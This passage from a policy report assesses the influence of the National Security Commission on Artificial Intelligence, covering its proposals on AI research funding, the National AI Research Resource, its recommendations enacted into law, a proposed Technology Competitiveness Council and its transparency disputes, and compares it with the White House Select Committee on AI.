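This approach seems to have been deliberate. According to NSCAI's *Commission Best Practices Briefing* (2020), which the advocacy group EPIC obtained through a records request, a commission's success depends on original ideas and on building a coalition to see them through.

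### What NSCAI said about research funding

NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) concluded that federal AI funding had "not kept pace with the growth or the potential of the field". Federal funding for computer science had grown by 12.7 percent in five years, while tenure-track university positions in the field had grown by 118 percent. NSF raised its core AI funding to $165 million in 2018, but it still turned away $185 million in highly rated proposals, slightly more than the year before.

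NSCAI asked Congress to double funding for non-defense AI research to $2 billion for fiscal 2021. It proposed $450 million more for NSF, $300 million more for the Department of Energy and smaller increases for health, space, standards and fellowships. It also named six research areas to prioritize, including methods for testing AI systems. The Select Committee's plans don't propose funding amounts or say which research areas should come first.

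The commission anticipated two of the problems with federal AI spending figures. It wanted the money to pay for new research, not "re-labeled existing efforts". It also complained that OSTP would not publish each agency's AI figures until the summer of 2020, too late to help Congress much in deciding appropriations.

Non-defense AI research spending for fiscal 2021 was about $1.5 billion by NITRD's count, a large increase but well short of the $2 billion NSCAI had requested. NSCAI does not deserve all the credit for the increase. A month before its request, the President had already promised in his budget to double this spending by 2022, so NSCAI was mostly asking Congress to move faster.

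In March 2021 NSCAI called for non-defense AI research funding to double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. The administration's fiscal 2026 request for AI research was $2.8 billion, less than a tenth of that target, even though the request included defense research.

The target was still a benchmark in 2024, when the bipartisan Senate AI Working Group urged Congress and the executive branch in *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* to reach $32 billion a year "as soon as possible". The Select Committee has given Congress no comparable figure.

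### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource, a shared supply of computing power and data for researchers, is a good test of NSCAI's influence because its path from proposal to program is fairly easy to follow.

In March 2020, NSCAI argued that companies held most of the computing power and data that AI research needed, and that universities were falling behind. It asked Congress for $25 million for the first year of a five-year pilot. It also proposed a task force, led by NSF and OSTP, to write a roadmap within 180 days.

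Others were making the same case. That month, 22 universities led by Stanford called for a "National Research Cloud". In June 2020 Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced legislation for a task force. The 2019 executive order had also told agencies to improve AI researchers' access to federal data and computing. The Select Committee's own report on cloud computing came out too late to have prompted any of these proposals.

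Congress created the task force through the Initiative Act, part of the fiscal 2021 defense act. NSF and OSTP led it, as NSCAI had suggested. The law reserved four of the 12 seats, including the two leaders' seats, for representatives of the Interagency Committee. The Select Committee appears to serve as that committee.

The task force finished its roadmap in January 2023, two years after the Act became law, and estimated that the full resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. President Biden ordered a pilot that October, and NSF launched it in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 private and nonprofit partners.

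NSCAI's idea became law within ten months, but researchers waited almost four years for the pilot. The universities and their supporters in Congress might have secured the task force without NSCAI, although a ready-made proposal from a commission that Congress had created must have helped. After NSCAI closed, agencies with seats on the Select Committee took on the work.

### How many of its recommendations became law?

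There seems to be no complete and independent count. Three partial ones give some idea of the scale:

- **13 provisions.** Representative James Langevin said that NSCAI's first set of recommendations had led to 13 provisions in the fiscal 2021 defense act, most of them about the AI workforce. He was speaking at a March 2021 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Final Recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2021).
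- **19 recommendations.** Tara Rigler, a former NSCAI spokesperson, gave this higher figure for the same act in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021). NSCAI had published a second set of recommendations in July 2020, which may explain the difference.
- **54 "pieces of legislation".** By June 2022, that many items written by the commission had become law, according to The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022). These are probably provisions within larger laws, not 54 separate acts.

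Langevin had championed the package and Rigler had worked for NSCAI, so neither was a neutral observer. The figure of 54 also doesn't give a success rate, because the final report alone had more than 100 recommendations, NSCAI had made others before it, and Congress may need several provisions to carry out one recommendation.

Congress also required a response to the NSCAI recommendations it did not enact. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022) describes a section requiring the Secretary of Defense to report on each recommendation concerning the department, with either a plan for carrying it out or a reason for not doing so. No agency appears to have a similar duty to respond to each item in the Select Committee's plans.

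Megan Lamberth wrote in CNAS's *The FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021) that the act included several recommendations from NSCAI's final report, though she wanted it to do more on recruiting talent and on research infrastructure. Her colleague Martijn Rasser pointed out that the act also set up a commission on biotechnology whose duties "mirror" those of NSCAI. This suggests that lawmakers considered NSCAI a useful model.

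NSCAI's part in the broader legislation on competition with China is harder to measure. Schmidt said the commission "played a big role" in getting a competition bill through the Senate in 2021, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs*. He had an interest in saying so, but Senator Michael Bennet also credited NSCAI's recommendations for his amendments. The bill led to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, but chip companies lobbied for it too.

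Several of the commission's most ambitious proposals failed. Besides the $32 billion a year, NSCAI wanted a Digital Service Academy, an accredited university that would train technologists for government. Members of Congress from both parties praised the idea at the March 2021 hearing, but no such academy seems to have opened. NSCAI also wanted green cards for everyone who earned an AI doctorate at an accredited US university, but Congress does not seem to have approved that either. The proposals that succeeded tended to be narrower, and many could go into a defense bill that Congress was going to pass anyway.

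Senior figures praised the final report highly. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics After Defense Commission Releases Final* (2021) reported that Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, called it "probably the most important commission report since the 9/11 Commission". Her praise, given within weeks of the release, is better evidence of the attention the report received than of its effects.

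### The proposed Technology Competitiveness Council

NSCAI's main criticism of White House coordination was that no organization there could pull together economic, security and science policy, which left the President and Vice President to settle disputes between separate councils. The commission made this argument in *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, a chapter of its final report.

NSCAI proposed a Technology Competitiveness Council, chaired by the Vice President and run day to day by a new assistant to the President. Its draft executive order gave seats to the OMB director and the secretaries of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy, among others. The council would write a national technology strategy every year and "synchronize budgets and strategies" in consultation with OMB.

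The draft order preserved OMB's budgetary functions and agencies' existing lines of authority, much as the 2019 executive order did, so the council could not have overruled OMB. Like the Select Committee, the council would have had to persuade OMB, but a Vice President is far better placed to do that than a group of research officials.

NSCAI's summary of the chapter lists NSTC among the White House bodies with some responsibility for technology. It calls the existing councils "necessary but not sufficient" and says the new council would not replace NSTC. The summary does not mention the Select Committee. NSCAI's criticism of the committee is implied but quite severe. It described federal policy as "a compilation of disparate AI-related activities" almost three years after the White House set up the committee to coordinate AI research. But some of the criticism falls outside the committee's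 job, because NSCAI also had trade, immigration and export controls in mind.

CNAS's *Trust the Process* (2021) came to a similar view a month later. It judged the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and OSTP "not fully equipped" to create and carry out a technology strategy. It criticized OSTP for not using its power to convene agencies and for acting more as a technical adviser than as a strategic leader. This criticism does not name the Select Committee but applies to it indirectly, because OSTP's director co-chairs the committee.

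CNAS instead proposed a deputy national security adviser who would report to the heads of all three offices and be staffed by a new coordination office. President Biden had already put part of this idea into practice by appointing one official to technology posts at both OSTP and the National Security Council. CNAS warned that creating new organizations would be only a small step without the President's attention. Its assessment is not fully independent of NSCAI's because it drew on NSCAI's work.

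No President seems to have created the council that NSCAI proposed. Schmidt founded a private successor to the commission, the Special Competitive Studies Project. It could be expected to defend the commission's idea, and it has since written that the country still "lacks a hub" for long-term technology strategy.

### Industry ties and secrecy

NSCAI's members brought expertise that a group of officials might lack, but they also had conflicts of interest. The commissioners included Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google. All four companies sell cloud computing, and NSCAI recommended building the research resource through partnerships with the private sector rather than in a government-run data center.

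This is a reason to check NSCAI's advice on government purchasing against other sources. It does not show that the proposal was bad, since universities with no cloud services to sell wanted much the same thing. The Batch reported that critics also worried the commission's enthusiasm for military AI could drive an arms race.

NSCAI began its work largely in private. EPIC sued in September 2019 after failing to get the commission's records and information about its meetings. In December 2019, a federal court ruled that NSCAI was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 it ruled that the commission also had to follow the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings and public records.

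By the time it finished, NSCAI had held five public sessions, released more than 2,500 pages of records and posted more than 700 pages of drafts for comment. It voted to approve its final report at a public meeting, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). The commission described these steps as a commitment to transparency, though it was also complying with the court's rulings.

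The Select Committee is exempt from the advisory committee law, so it has never had to be as open as NSCAI. Outsiders can trace how NSCAI's recommendations developed, but not how the Select Committee's advice did. This may explain some of the gap in their apparent influence, since officials could have acted on the Select Committee's private advice without leaving any public sign of it.

### The advantage of a standing committee

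NSCAI closed seven months after its final report, so it could not question the Pentagon about its responses or update its advice when AI systems that write text and code came into wide use. It depended on Congress and the agencies to continue the work.

The Select Committee was able to revise its plan in 2023, and several of its members run agencies that can act on advice directly. A standing committee can also do routine work that would not interest a temporary commission, such as getting agencies to report their spending under common headings. But these advantages depend on the committee continuing to meet and publish, and there has been little public sign that it has done either since 2023.

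### Who coordinates federal AI work now?

Calls for stronger leadership continued after NSCAI ended. In January 2025, a Stanford HAI white paper on federal AI policy again emphasized the need for senior-level leadership. Since then, the second Trump administration has divided the work among several bodies.

OSTP led the AI Action Plan. OMB convenes a council of agencies' chief AI officers on the government's own use of AI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models to speed up research.

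The Genesis Mission is the most likely place for the Select Committee to have a role. The President's order makes his science adviser, OSTP director Michael Kratsios, responsible for coordinating agencies through the NSTC. Kratsios could easily use the committee for this, but the order does not appear to mention it, and there is no public evidence that he has done so.

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force is further from the committee's work, since neither of its leaders oversees civilian research funding. It may be closer to the powerful central body that NSCAI wanted, but there is no sign so far that it has any influence over research budgets or that the Select Committee is involved in it.
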